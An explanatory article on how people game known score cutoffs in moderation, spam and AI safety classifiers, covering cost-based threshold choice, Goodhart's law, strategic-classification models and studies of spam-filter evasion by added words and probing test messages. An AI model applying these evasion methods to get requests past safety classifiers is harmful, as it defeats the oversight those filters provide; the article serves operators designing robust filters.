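# Gaming of known cutoffs in content and intent classifiers

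## How a safety classifier turns a score into a decision

A safety classifier is a model that estimates how likely a message, image or request is to break a rule. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, social media platforms use them to find abuse, and AI companies use them to stop requests to chatbots for dangerous help. The model gives each item a score, and on a scale from 0 to 1, a higher score means the item is more likely to break the rule. Whoever runs the system picks a cutoff, or threshold, which is the score at which the treatment of the item changes. With a cutoff of 0.70, a comment that scores 0.69 appears on the site and one that scores 0.70 does not.

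People who post on the site may know the cutoff or work it out, and some will then rewrite a comment until it scores just below it. Gaming here means changing an item to lower its score without making it correspondingly less harmful. This is a problem for whoever set the cutoff, because the figures that justified 0.70 came from people who were not yet gaming it.

### What the classifier judges

A content classifier assesses what a text, image or video contains. In an example from the documentation for Moderation API, a commercial service that scores text for websites, the harmless sentence "Only hobbits live in the shire" scores 0.27 for toxicity. The service flags an item when its score for a label exceeds the cutoff, which is 0.5 by default, so this sentence passes. The suggested cutoff in the documentation for customers who want to be more cautious is 0.25, at which the service would flag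 the sentence even though its score is unchanged.

The score and the decision can come from different companies. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) describes platforms that buy scores from outside services on narrow questions, such as whether a picture shows a weapon or a rude gesture. The platform then has to find the cutoffs that turn those scores into a decision under its own policy.

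An intent classifier estimates the purpose of a request. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can use exactly the same words to ask an AI assistant how to open a front door without the key. A content classifier would give both requests the same score for lock-picking, but an intent classifier has to estimate each person's purpose from the rest of the conversation. The same problem arises on a larger scale in computer security, where a server's owner and an intruder both want to know its weaknesses.

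Content and intent classifiers overlap. Hive, another moderation company, sorts violent language into levels from 0 to 3 in its published class definitions, *Text Moderation*. A threat belongs at level 3 only if it comes across as serious, deliberate and realistic, and an obvious joke drops to level 1. Choosing between these levels means judging the speaker's intent from the words alone. Intent is harder to check afterwards than content. A second reader can settle whether a comment contains an insult, but the question about the door doesn't show whose door it was, and the operator may never find out. Published error rates for intent classifiers therefore deserve more suspicion than those for content classifiers.

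### Choosing the cutoff

A cutoff produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

To compare cutoffs, an operator takes a sample of items that people have labelled and works out two rates for each cutoff. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the system blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. This pair of rates is the cutoff's operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, plots the operating points of all possible cutoffs, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. A system at the bottom left corner blocks nothing, one at the top right blocks everything,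 and one at the top left makes no mistakes. A system that guesses at random lies on the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

The curve shows what is available and leaves open which point to take. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that where harmless cases outnumber the others by 999 to 1, a rule that calls everything harmless is 99.9% accurate and catches nothing. Their alternative is to put a cost on each kind of error and minimise the expected cost per item:

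expected cost = (share harmful) × (1 − true positive rate) × (cost of a false negative) + (share harmless) × (false positive rate) × (cost of a false positive)

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 comments, 500 are harmful and 9,500 are harmless. The platform gives each false positive a weight of 1 and each false negative a weight of 5.

| Cutoff | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Total cost |
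|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 50 | 760 | 1,010 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 100 | 190 | 690 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.50 stops 50 more harmful comments, which reduces the total penalty by 250, but blocks 570 more harmless ones, which adds 570. So the platform stays at 0.70. If it had set the penalty for a false negative at 20, the totals would have been 2,190 at 0.70 and 1,760 at 0.50, and it would have chosen the lower cutoff. The two totals are equal when a false negative is 11.4 times as bad as a false positive. Few platforms could say with confidence whether their own ratio is above or below 11.4, and much of the argument about where to set a cutoff is about this ratio.

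The same comparison can be read off the ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett show that two operating points cost the same when the line joining them has a slope of

(cost of a false positive × share harmless) ÷ (cost of a false negative × share harmful)

which in the example is 0.95 ÷ 0.25, or 3.8. The line from the 0.70 point to the 0.50 point climbs by 0.10 while it moves right by 0.06, a slope of about 1.7. That is less than 3.8, so the extra detections are not worth their price. On a smooth curve the cheapest cutoff lies where the tangent has exactly the required slope. An operator who cannot put a price on a missed harm can instead fix a ceiling on the false positive rate and take the highest true positive rate below it, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The ceiling still implies a price, but nobody has to write it down.

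For a single item, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing the label with the lower expected cost, even if the other label is more probable. A bank, for example, may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. With costs of 1 and 5, the platform should block any comment whose chance of being harmful exceeds one in six. This would be inconsistent with a cutoff of 0.70 if scores were probabilities, but often they are not. In the example, 620 comments score between 0.50 and 0.70 and only 50 of them, about 8%, are harmful, so scores in that range greatly overstate the chance of harm. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking items in roughly the right order, and recommends finding the working cutoff by testing on data. Moderation API's documentation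 describes its 0.5 default as "50% confidence", but a customer would do well to test that on its own labelled comments before relying on it.

### Why the rule fails when people respond

Every count in the table comes from past comments. The best cutoff for those comments will be the best for future ones only if the future ones are similar, and Elkan calls the assumption of this kind of similarity one of the most fundamental in machine learning research.

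Provost and Fawcett observe that the amount of fraud changes from month to month, and the share of harmful comments on a platform surely does too. Such changes do little damage because the ROC curve stays the same: one of its two rates is calculated only from harmful items and the other only from harmless ones. Only the required slope changes, so the operator picks a new point on the same curve. Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities in the same situation, which holds as long as harmful and harmless items each look the way they used to.

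Gaming breaks that condition. Suppose that the senders of 200 of the 400 blocked comments learn that the cutoff is 0.70 and reword them to score 0.69 without removing the abuse. The platform now lets through 300 harmful comments instead of 100, and its cost rises from 690 to 1,690. The false positive rate stays at 0.02 while the true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and this pair of rates is not on the curve the operator drew. If the operator keeps relying on the old sample instead of labeling new comments, its cost estimate will remain 690.

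*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, argues that the standard practice of choosing the cost-minimising cutoff is optimal only when no rational attacker is trying to avoid detection. In its running example, an attacker tries to break into a server by guessing passwords, and the defender decides how many login attempts per second should trigger a manual inspection. If the threshold is too low, staff spend their time on users who forgot their passwords. If it is fixed and known, the attacker guesses at a rate just below it.

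The cutoff in the password case keeps some of its value, since the attacker has to guess more slowly and is less likely to get in. How far this applies to text depends on how much rewording reduces a message's harm along with its score. If an author softens a threat until it frightens nobody, its score falls and it does less harm, so the filter has worked. But if the author rewrites it in unfamiliar slang, it may get the same low score and frighten its target just as much as before.

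### Goodhart's law

Economists described the same problem long before content filters existed. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated the idea for accounting and management, saying that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Most people now quote the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

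Strathern's sentence covers several failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The paper starts with a regulator that, much like a content filter, cannot observe the property that matters and so permits whatever passes a threshold on some proxy.

- In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The comments that a filter lets through include harmful ones that the model happened to underrate, and nobody needs to have tried anything.
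- The extremal variant arises when selection pushes into an unusual range, where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relation.
- In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals breaks it.

Gaming a cutoff belongs to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, though it often works through the other variants. A sender who drafts several versions of an abusive comment and posts the one with the lowest score is deliberately selecting for the model's errors, which makes the regressional problem worse than it would be by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant connect the adversarial variant with the related Campbell's law, which holds that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will come under.

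Higher accuracy on old comments reduces the regressional error, although Manheim and Garrabrant hold that any inexact measure will have some. That accuracy gives the operator much less assurance against an adversary, who is looking for comments unlike the old ones.

Not everyone who adapts to a classifier is an adversary. Strategic classification is the study of how people change what they submit in response to a known rule. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) expect a rule's predictive power to deteriorate once people learn to adapt to it. Their example is credit scoring, where borrowers who would repay anyway open extra credit lines to raise their scores. Similarly, members of a health forum might reword an innocent question about anatomy to keep its score under the cutoff. A platform that finds many comments just under its cutoff knows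 that people are adapting to it, but still has to find out which of them mean harm.

### How a cutoff becomes known

Default cutoffs are often published in the documentation. Moderation API publishes its default of 0.5. Customers can set a separate cutoff for every label, but if they keep the default, anyone who finds out which service the site uses can look it up. Software libraries have defaults too. In scikit-learn, a widely used open-source machine learning library, the standard cutoff is 0.5 for a two-way classifier that outputs probabilities. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the library's documentation, describes this cutoff as "most likely not optimal" for the task at hand. A team that never chooses a cutoff therefore tends to end up with one that is badly placed and easy to guess.

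Published definitions can reveal a classifier's boundary without stating a numeric cutoff. Hive, for example, explains that a direct statement of coming violence falls under level 3 and a hypothetical one under level 2. Customers need this information to decide which levels to block, but anyone else can read it too.

SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source spam filter, is free to download, including its rules and default cutoff. Lisý and colleagues assume an attacker with this kind of access, who may run a private copy of the classifier to verify that an attack will go undetected. A copy is more useful to an attacker than the cutoff alone, because someone who knows only that the cutoff is 0.70 can't tell whether a draft will score 0.65 or 0.75.

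Employees, contractors and customers with access to the settings can also leak the figure, which is short enough to pass on in conversation.

Each decision also reveals something about the cutoff. Users who can see scores know that it lies between the highest score that passed and the lowest that did not, and a hundred decisions spread evenly over the scale would locate it to within about 0.01. Most users can't see scores, only that one post stayed up and a similar one came down. From a few such cases they form a rough idea of what the system allows, and they will act on it when they write their next post, though it may be wrong.

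## Working out how users will respond to a known cutoff

An operator who expects users to adapt to a known cutoff can try to predict how they will respond before choosing the cutoff. Most attempts start from the model in *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. Its opening example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to consider how many books an applicant's family owns. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody reads.

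### The best response

The model has two players, a designer and a user. The designer publishes a classifier and cannot change it afterward. The user sees the classifier and may then change an item before submitting it. Changes take effort or money, and both players know how much. Economists call a game played in this order a Stackelberg game. The designer wants to make the right decision about the original item, and the user wants to pass without spending more than passing is worth.

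Starting from an item x, the user's best response is

the item y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts y and −1 if it rejects y, and c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection. A user leaves an item alone if it already passes. Otherwise, the user finds the passing version with the lowest cost and switches to it if that cost is less than 2.

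With a score and a cutoff, the calculation needs only four numbers: the starting score s, the cutoff t, the gain from passing G, and the cost k of lowering the score by one whole unit. The user picks the new score s′, no higher than s, that maximises

(G if s′ < t, otherwise 0) − k × (s − s′)

The user either moves the item to just under t or leaves it where it is, because going further below t adds cost and gains nothing. Moving is worthwhile only if k × (s − t) is less than G. The user's reach is therefore G ÷ k, the distance above the cutoff at which moving stops being worthwhile. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) uses the same rule with the gain fixed at 1, so the reach there is 1 divided by the cost per unit.

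### A worked example

Suppose a platform has a cutoff of 0.70, passing is worth 10 to the user, and the user must spend 50 per unit to lower the score. Both figures can be in money or both in minutes. The reach is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20.

| Starting score | Cost of getting down to the cutoff | Gain minus cost | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 10 | Posts it unchanged, and it passes |
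| 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Lowers it to just under 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Lowers it to just under 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 12.5 | −2.5 | Leaves it, and the filter blocks it |

Items that start between 0.70 and 0.90 all end up just under 0.70, and those above 0.90 keep their original scores. If high scores do correspond to serious harm, the filter still catches the worst items.

The damage from this depends on how many items start close enough to the cutoff for their authors to get them below it. In the earlier sample of 10,000 comments, a cutoff of 0.70 blocked 400 harmful comments and 190 harmless ones. Suppose 300 of those harmful comments and 170 of the harmless ones score below 0.90, and all their authors revise them to get below the cutoff. The platform then lets through 400 harmful comments instead of 100 and blocks 20 harmless ones instead of 190. If each missed harmful comment counts as 5 and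 each false positive as 1, the weighted error total rises from 690 to 2,020.

If the gain doubles to 20, the reach doubles to 0.40. The scale ends only 0.30 above the cutoff, so every blocked item is now worth rewriting. A tool that halves the cost to 25 per unit has the same effect. The reach exceeds 0.30 once the gain passes 15 or the cost falls below about 33. The operator controls neither the gain nor the cost. A spammer's gain rises when the advertiser pays more per sale, and one person can lower the cost for thousands by writing a tool they all use. The operator could offset a longer reach with a stricter cutoff, but that would block more harmless items.

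### Where the cost comes from

A cost of 50 per unit may be reasonable for text, even though typing a different sentence takes seconds, because effort is only part of the cost. Hardt and colleagues measure a spammer's cost mainly by how much less useful the message becomes when it is changed. A message meant to spread a link to malware is nearly worthless to its sender without the link, but the sender can freely change its length, which hardly matters.

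A user who has several ways to lower the score will choose the one that costs least. Removing the link from an advertisement might lower its score by 0.10 and cost the sender 8 in lost sales, while rewriting the opening paragraph lowers it by the same amount for 5. The sender rewrites the opening, at a cost of 50 per unit of score. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a general version of this for classifiers that add up weighted features. The most that a user can change the score is the amount they can alter their features before the cost exceeds the gain, multiplied by how strongly the score reacts to the alteration that changes it most for a given cost. Users can therefore lower their scores less against a filter that relies on things the sender can't do without than against an equally accurate filter that relies on wording.

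A constant cost per unit is also a simplification, because users run out of easy edits. If the cost is instead 250 times the square of the change, the reach is still 0.20, but doubling the gain extends it only to 0.28, and items above 0.98 stay blocked. An operator who has measured the cost of small changes should be careful about extrapolating to large ones.

Hardt and colleagues get their most useful results for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each version of a message has a fixed value to its sender, and the cost of a change is whatever value the sender loses. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues object in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) that, for any two versions, changing one into the other then has no cost in at least one direction. A student with good grades and modest test results would have to work to get modest grades and good test results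 instead, and the reverse change would also take work. The assumption fits spam better, since a spammer who replaces a weak advertisement with a stronger one loses only the time it takes to write.

### Gaming, compliance and nervous rewording

Three users each revise a comment, lowering its score from 0.80 to 0.69. The first rewrites an insult in slang. The second deletes an insult but keeps the accompanying criticism. The third is asking for advice about an abusive message she received, and summarises it instead of quoting it because she is afraid that the filter will block her.

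| Change | Harm before | Harm after | What the operator should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult put into slang | High | High | The filter has missed a harmful comment |
| Insult deleted | High | Low | The filter has worked |
| Quotation summarised | None | None | The filter was wrong about the original and has cost a harmless user some effort |

The formula predicts all three changes and gives them the same cost, 5.5. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes the first two by their effects. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the underlying fact, while improvement changes the fact. The test is counterfactual and asks what the true label would have been if the author had made this change to the original.

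The basic model assumes that a user's changes don't improve the item. Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against the original item, and Sundaram and colleagues state that the changes leave the true label the same. A platform that measured accuracy this way would count it as a mistake when the filter let the second comment through, because the original was abusive, but a moderator should judge the version that people will read.

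The third author's rewording improves the platform's figures. In the worked example, false positives fall from 190 to 20 because 170 harmless users have reworded their comments. If those comments originally scored 0.80 on average, the users have spent about 5 units of effort each, or 850 in total, getting round the filter's mistakes. Milli and colleagues use the term "social burden" for the average effort that people who deserve to pass must make to do so, which error rates do not measure.

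*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that methods for separating gaming from improvement usually rely on knowing in advance which features affect the outcome, which designers often don't know. A moderator can avoid this problem by reading the final comment, but it remains for an intent classifier because a reworded request may not show its purpose any better than the original did.

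### Users who misjudge the rule

So far every user has known that the cutoff is exactly 0.70. Suppose instead that a user knows only that it lies between 0.65 and 0.75 and considers every value in that range equally likely. Within the range, lowering the score by another 0.01 costs 0.5 and raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1. The user therefore gains by continuing to just under 0.65, which is 0.05 further than necessary. The extra distance costs 2.5, so items that start between 0.85 and 0.90 are no longer worth changing.

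The same uncertainty affects people whose comments would pass anyway. If a comment scores 0.68, for example, its author still sees a 30% chance of a block and spends 1.5 to remove that risk.

This user knows how uncertain the cutoff is and leaves room for error. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) instead models users who misjudge how much each feature counts towards the score. They can change an item more than necessary or too little to pass, put in effort when they have no chance, or give up when they could have passed. They can also change an item that would have passed anyway, or do nothing because they wrongly think it will pass.

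An experiment in September 2024 tested whether people make such mistakes by giving 100 participants a planning task. Each participant had ten hours to divide between parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the interview, and saw a bar chart that correctly showed how much each part counted. With two parts of equal weight, 21 of 27 people found the best division. With four parts of unequal weight, only 1 of 24 did, and people tended to put too little time into the part that counted most. A user who has learned the cutoff may know less than these participants, who could see the weights. But a spammer who sends messages every day has many chances to practise, which the participants did not have.

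Users' mistakes can hurt the operator as well as help. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the designer can do worse with confused users than with rational ones if the people who deserve to pass are the ones who tend to stop short of the cutoff. In a comment filter, harmless authors would reword their comments too little and stay blocked, while abusive authors would reword theirs more than necessary and get through.

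*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the rational user with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. Someone setting a cutoff more urgently needs to know how large users' errors are, since that determines how many attempts fail.

### Users who differ, and users who do nothing

The best evidence on how much people differ comes from a field experiment in Kenya, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, much as lenders' apps do to calculate credit scores. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for changing one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent. The researchers used the size of the response to work out how hard each behaviour was to change.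 Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming, which depends on other people.

Gaming ability also varied widely. Someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. If the worked example's cost of 50 per unit applies to the less able user, the more able one has a cost of 20 and a reach of 0.50, which covers everything above the cutoff. Phone habits are very different from abusive comments, so 2.5 is only a rough guide, and the gap between professional spammers and casual users may well be larger. Still, a reach calculated for the average user reveals little about what the most able users, who matter most, can do.

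Users also differ in how much they gain from passing. Sundaram and colleagues let each person put a different value on the outcome, including a negative one. They give the example of virus testing early in a pandemic, when people who could work from home wanted a test and people who would lose their income after a positive result did not. Few people want a filter to block them, though some might so that they can complain about censorship. More often, a user gains almost nothing from passing and will drop a comment rather than rewrite it.

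Some users don't respond to a cutoff because they haven't heard of it or don't care. If 40% of the authors within reach never change anything, the forecast number of harmful comments let through in that range falls from 300 to 180. People who post harmful material for money are probably less likely than others to leave their posts unchanged, so the operator should estimate the share who don't respond separately for harmful and harmless items.

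### When the operator doesn't know the cost

The model assumes that the designer knows what manipulation costs, but in practice the designer has to guess. If the designer estimates the cost at 40 to 60 per unit, the reach is between 0.17 and 0.25, and the highest score worth changing is between 0.87 and 0.95. How much the uncertainty matters depends on how many items start between 0.87 and 0.95.

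For any two different cost functions of the kind they study, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld construct a worst-case set of examples in which a classifier that makes no mistakes under one cost does no better than chance under the other. Even when the data follow normal distributions, small errors in the assumed cost can still seriously reduce accuracy if the classifier uses many features. They propose that the designer list all the plausible costs and choose the classifier whose worst result over that list is best. For the operator with a range of 40 to 60, this would mean checking each candidate cutoff against the whole range before choosing one.

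Two other tests are more encouraging, because methods given the wrong costs of gaming still did better than methods that assumed nobody would respond. Hardt and colleagues took 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and assigned a rough cost to changing each of 15 features. They then trained their classifier on deliberately wrong costs and let simulated spammers respond according to the true ones. It was still more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where their method assumed costs twice as high as the real ones and ignored links between behaviours. Its average squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 when it had the right costs and about 3,960 for an ordinary regression that ignored gaming. They picked the example to show how badly ordinary methods can fail,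 so the size of the gap isn't typical.

The effort needed to game a classifier can also depend on what the operator does. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models this with a simulated admissions process, and finds an advantage in anticipating how the designer's decisions will affect that effort. For example, announcing a cutoff of 0.70 gives someone a reason to write a tool for getting under it, which may make evasion easier than it was when the platform measured it before the announcement.

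### The jumps that seldom appear

If users responded exactly as the formula predicts, the scores in the worked example would spike just under 0.70, and none would fall between 0.70 and 0.90. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that rational users with perfect information must produce a jump like this if they respond at all. They object to the model because real data seldom contain one.

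One of their examples is American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for loans at the best rates, yet a dataset from 2003 shows no jump there. Another is Yelp, which rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star. Restaurants have a reason to post fake reviews that lift them over a rounding point, but researchers found no significant jump at those points either.

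On New York high school exams, the number of scores jumped just above the cutoffs because the teachers who marked the exams were raising scores to that level. The jump disappeared after marking reforms in 2012, although students still had a strong incentive to pass. The teachers had known the rule exactly and could give any score they liked, while students had less precise knowledge of the rule and less precise control over their scores.

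Letting costs differ between users doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cost per unit is 100 for a third of users, 50 for another third and 20 for the rest, so that their reaches are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. The higher an item starts, the fewer users respond, but all who respond stop just under 0.70, and the range from 0.70 to 0.80 is still empty.

Users who never respond would fill the gap, but they can keep the cutoff from settling when an operator repeatedly refits it to the latest data. When everyone responds, some cutoff is the best one for the data it produces, and refitting can settle there. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier with one feature, no such cutoff exists if some randomly chosen users never respond and the rest respond perfectly. Refitting then moves the cutoff back and forth, which happened in their simulation even when only 1% of users never responded.

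In their alternative model, noisy response, each user still makes the best response, but to a slightly wrong version of the rule, and the errors average zero. The error can represent a wrong belief about the cutoff or poor control over the score. Suppose users' beliefs about the cutoff in the worked example centre on 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Of the authors whose comments start at 0.85, about half stop too high and stay blocked, about a sixth think the cutoff is out of reach and give up, and about a third get through, whereas all of them would have got through with perfect information. The spike becomes a low hump around 0.70.

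Jagadeesan and colleagues compare many models in which nobody puts more effort into passing than passing is worth to them. Under certain conditions, assuming perfect responses leads to the strictest cutoff of any of these models and the heaviest social burden. An operator who plans for perfect gaming when users are actually clumsy will burden harmless people to guard against a threat that doesn't exist. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, also describes the sharp jumps as often unrealistic and noisy response as more robust.

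How far the objection applies to a content filter depends on its users. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that credit scores might look smooth for other reasons, such as lenders using different cutoffs. A borrower can't choose a credit score, but someone with a private copy of a spam filter can edit a message and check the score until it falls just under the cutoff, which is close to what the New York teachers could do. The exact model better predicts that person's behavior. Noisy response suits ordinary users who make one attempt, although those who are blocked and try again will be less wrong the second time. Most platforms have both kinds of user, and can look for bunching just under the cutoff to judge how many are tuning their messages to the score.

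### What to estimate before setting a cutoff

Exact figures are out of reach for most operators, but even rough ones would show whether the reach is closer to 0.05 or 0.50.

- The gain from passing. For commercial spam, this is roughly the revenue from one delivered message. For other users, the time they spend on rewriting or appealing after a block gives a minimum.
- The cost of lowering the score, and how much it varies. The operator can pay testers to bring a sample of blocked items down to several target scores while keeping them useful to the sender, and record the time taken and what the items lost. Björkegren and colleagues first held focus groups to find the easiest methods, since users will find them eventually. Experienced testers should take part as well as beginners.
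- What users believe about the cutoff. Volunteers who get one attempt and a reward for passing will show by their final scores how far they overshoot or fall short. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that experiments on individuals can often measure this error before the classifier goes into use.
- The share of users who respond. Counting how many people submit a changed version after a block gives a minimum, because it misses those who adjusted their first draft.
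- The number of harmful and harmless items within reach. This requires people to label a sample of items that scored between the cutoff and the top of the reach, taken from a period before users knew the cutoff.
- The harm that remains after rewriting. Reviewers can compare the original and final versions of the testers' items without seeing either score. If most of the harm has gone by the time an item passes, a long reach is much less of a worry.

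## What users have done in spam filtering and content moderation

The best-response model assumes that a user knows the cutoff and can work out an item's score. Spammers nearly met both conditions in the early 2000s, because anyone could download and study one of the most popular spam filters. People who evade moderation on social media have usually known much less. An operator needs to know which kind of user it faces, because users who tune their messages to the cutoff will react when it changes, but those who have learned to misspell a banned word may not notice.

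### A spam filter with public scores

Each rule in SpamAssassin, the open-source filter, checks an email for one feature and has a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the rules that match and treats the email as spam if the total reaches a required score. This score is 5.0 by default, according to *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page on the project's wiki. An early settings file, *user prefs.template*, has the same default and gives the address of a web page that lists the tests with their default weights. The default was still 5 in version 4.0.2.

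Suppose an advertisement matches three rules with weights of 2.6, 1.9 and 1.1. The total is 5.6, which is above the cutoff of 5, so the filter would block it. A sender who looks up the weights can see that avoiding any one of the rules would bring the total below 5, and drop whichever feature matters least to sales. The sender can also run the filter on their own computer and check the total before sending the advertisement.

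That total is only an estimate of what the recipient's filter will calculate. The wiki describes a cutoff of 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for one person's mail, and advises internet providers to be more lenient. Whoever runs the filter can also change the weights, and part of the total can come from a component that learns from the mail at that site. A draft that scores 4.9 on the sender's computer may score 5.3 elsewhere, so a careful spammer would leave some margin, like the user who knew only that the cutoff lay between 0.65 and 0.75. Because the weights are public, spammers could tune their messages this way, but that doesn't show how many did.

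### What full knowledge of the filter is worth

By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they changed their tricks whenever the filters caught up. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat this as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about it. Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight:

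weight of a word = ln (share of spam that contains the word ÷ share of legitimate email that contains it)

A word has a weight of about 1.4 if it is four times as common in spam as in legitimate email, and about −1.4 if the reverse is true. The filter adds up the weights, adjusts for how common spam is overall, and blocks the email if the total exceeds the cutoff. The spammer knows all the weights and chooses the best response to the filter.

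In the simulations, the spammer gained 20 points for getting an email through and lost 1 point for each word added, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. In other versions, the spammer lost points for each character added or replaced words with synonyms. One set of test emails came from a linguistics mailing list that had received 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expected a response |
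|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from missing about a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The other filter estimated, for each email that looked legitimate, how likely it was that a spammer had produced it by disguising a more obvious spam email. This worked well partly because the simulated spammers always made the smallest change that got an email past the filter, so their disguises were predictable. A real spammer who added a few unnecessary words would presumably be harder to recognise.

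The filter designed to anticipate spammers' responses also blocked no legitimate email in the word-adding test, while the ordinary filter blocked 2. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer who knows the filter is unlikely to send unaltered spam, so an email that looks blatantly like spam is more likely to be genuine. This reasoning holds in a simulation where every spammer adapts, but in a real inbox it could let through spam from senders who don't adapt.

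Over many rounds of the word-adding game, spammers and the filter took turns adapting and never reached a stable outcome. The words that spammers added became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped those words, and went back to them once the filter counted them that way again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

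### Finding the boundary with test messages

Lowd and Meek (2005) point out in *Adversarial Learning* that spammers rarely know everything about a filter. They studied how well a spammer could evade one using only an email account behind it. The spammer sends a message to the account, sees whether the filter blocks it, changes a few words and tries again, without seeing a score or being told the cutoff.

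Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are chosen specifically to separate spam from legitimate email. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate email. A simulated spammer then searched for a version of a blocked message that would pass with as few added or disguised words as possible. The search failed at the first step in 16% of attempts against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. More than half of the remaining searches found a version that needed at most 17% more changes than the true minimum, and no version needed more than 50% more.

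With a list of 1,000 words, the search took a median of between 9,000 and 25,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 119,000 for the maximum entropy filter and 261,000 for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer messages. Hiding the cutoff therefore doesn't stop a patient spammer from getting just under it, though it may force the spammer to send thousands of nearly identical messages, which an operator might notice.

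A spammer who can't send test messages has to guess which words look innocent to the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Words added | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
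| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Words found with test messages | About 30 | About 30 |

Random words made an email look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of attempts to fool such filters, cites this work as showing that random and common words don't help against naive Bayes. But a spammer could do much better by comparing public samples of spam and ordinary English, without access to the filter. With access, the spammer needed even fewer words, about 30.

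The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to evade. With the false positive rate held at 10%, it missed 31% fewer spam messages. The spammer with the full dictionary and test messages needed a median of only 10 changes to get past it, compared with 23 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter gave more words very large weights, so each well-chosen word lowered the total further. An operator who compares two classifiers only on old messages could well pick the one that is easier to game.

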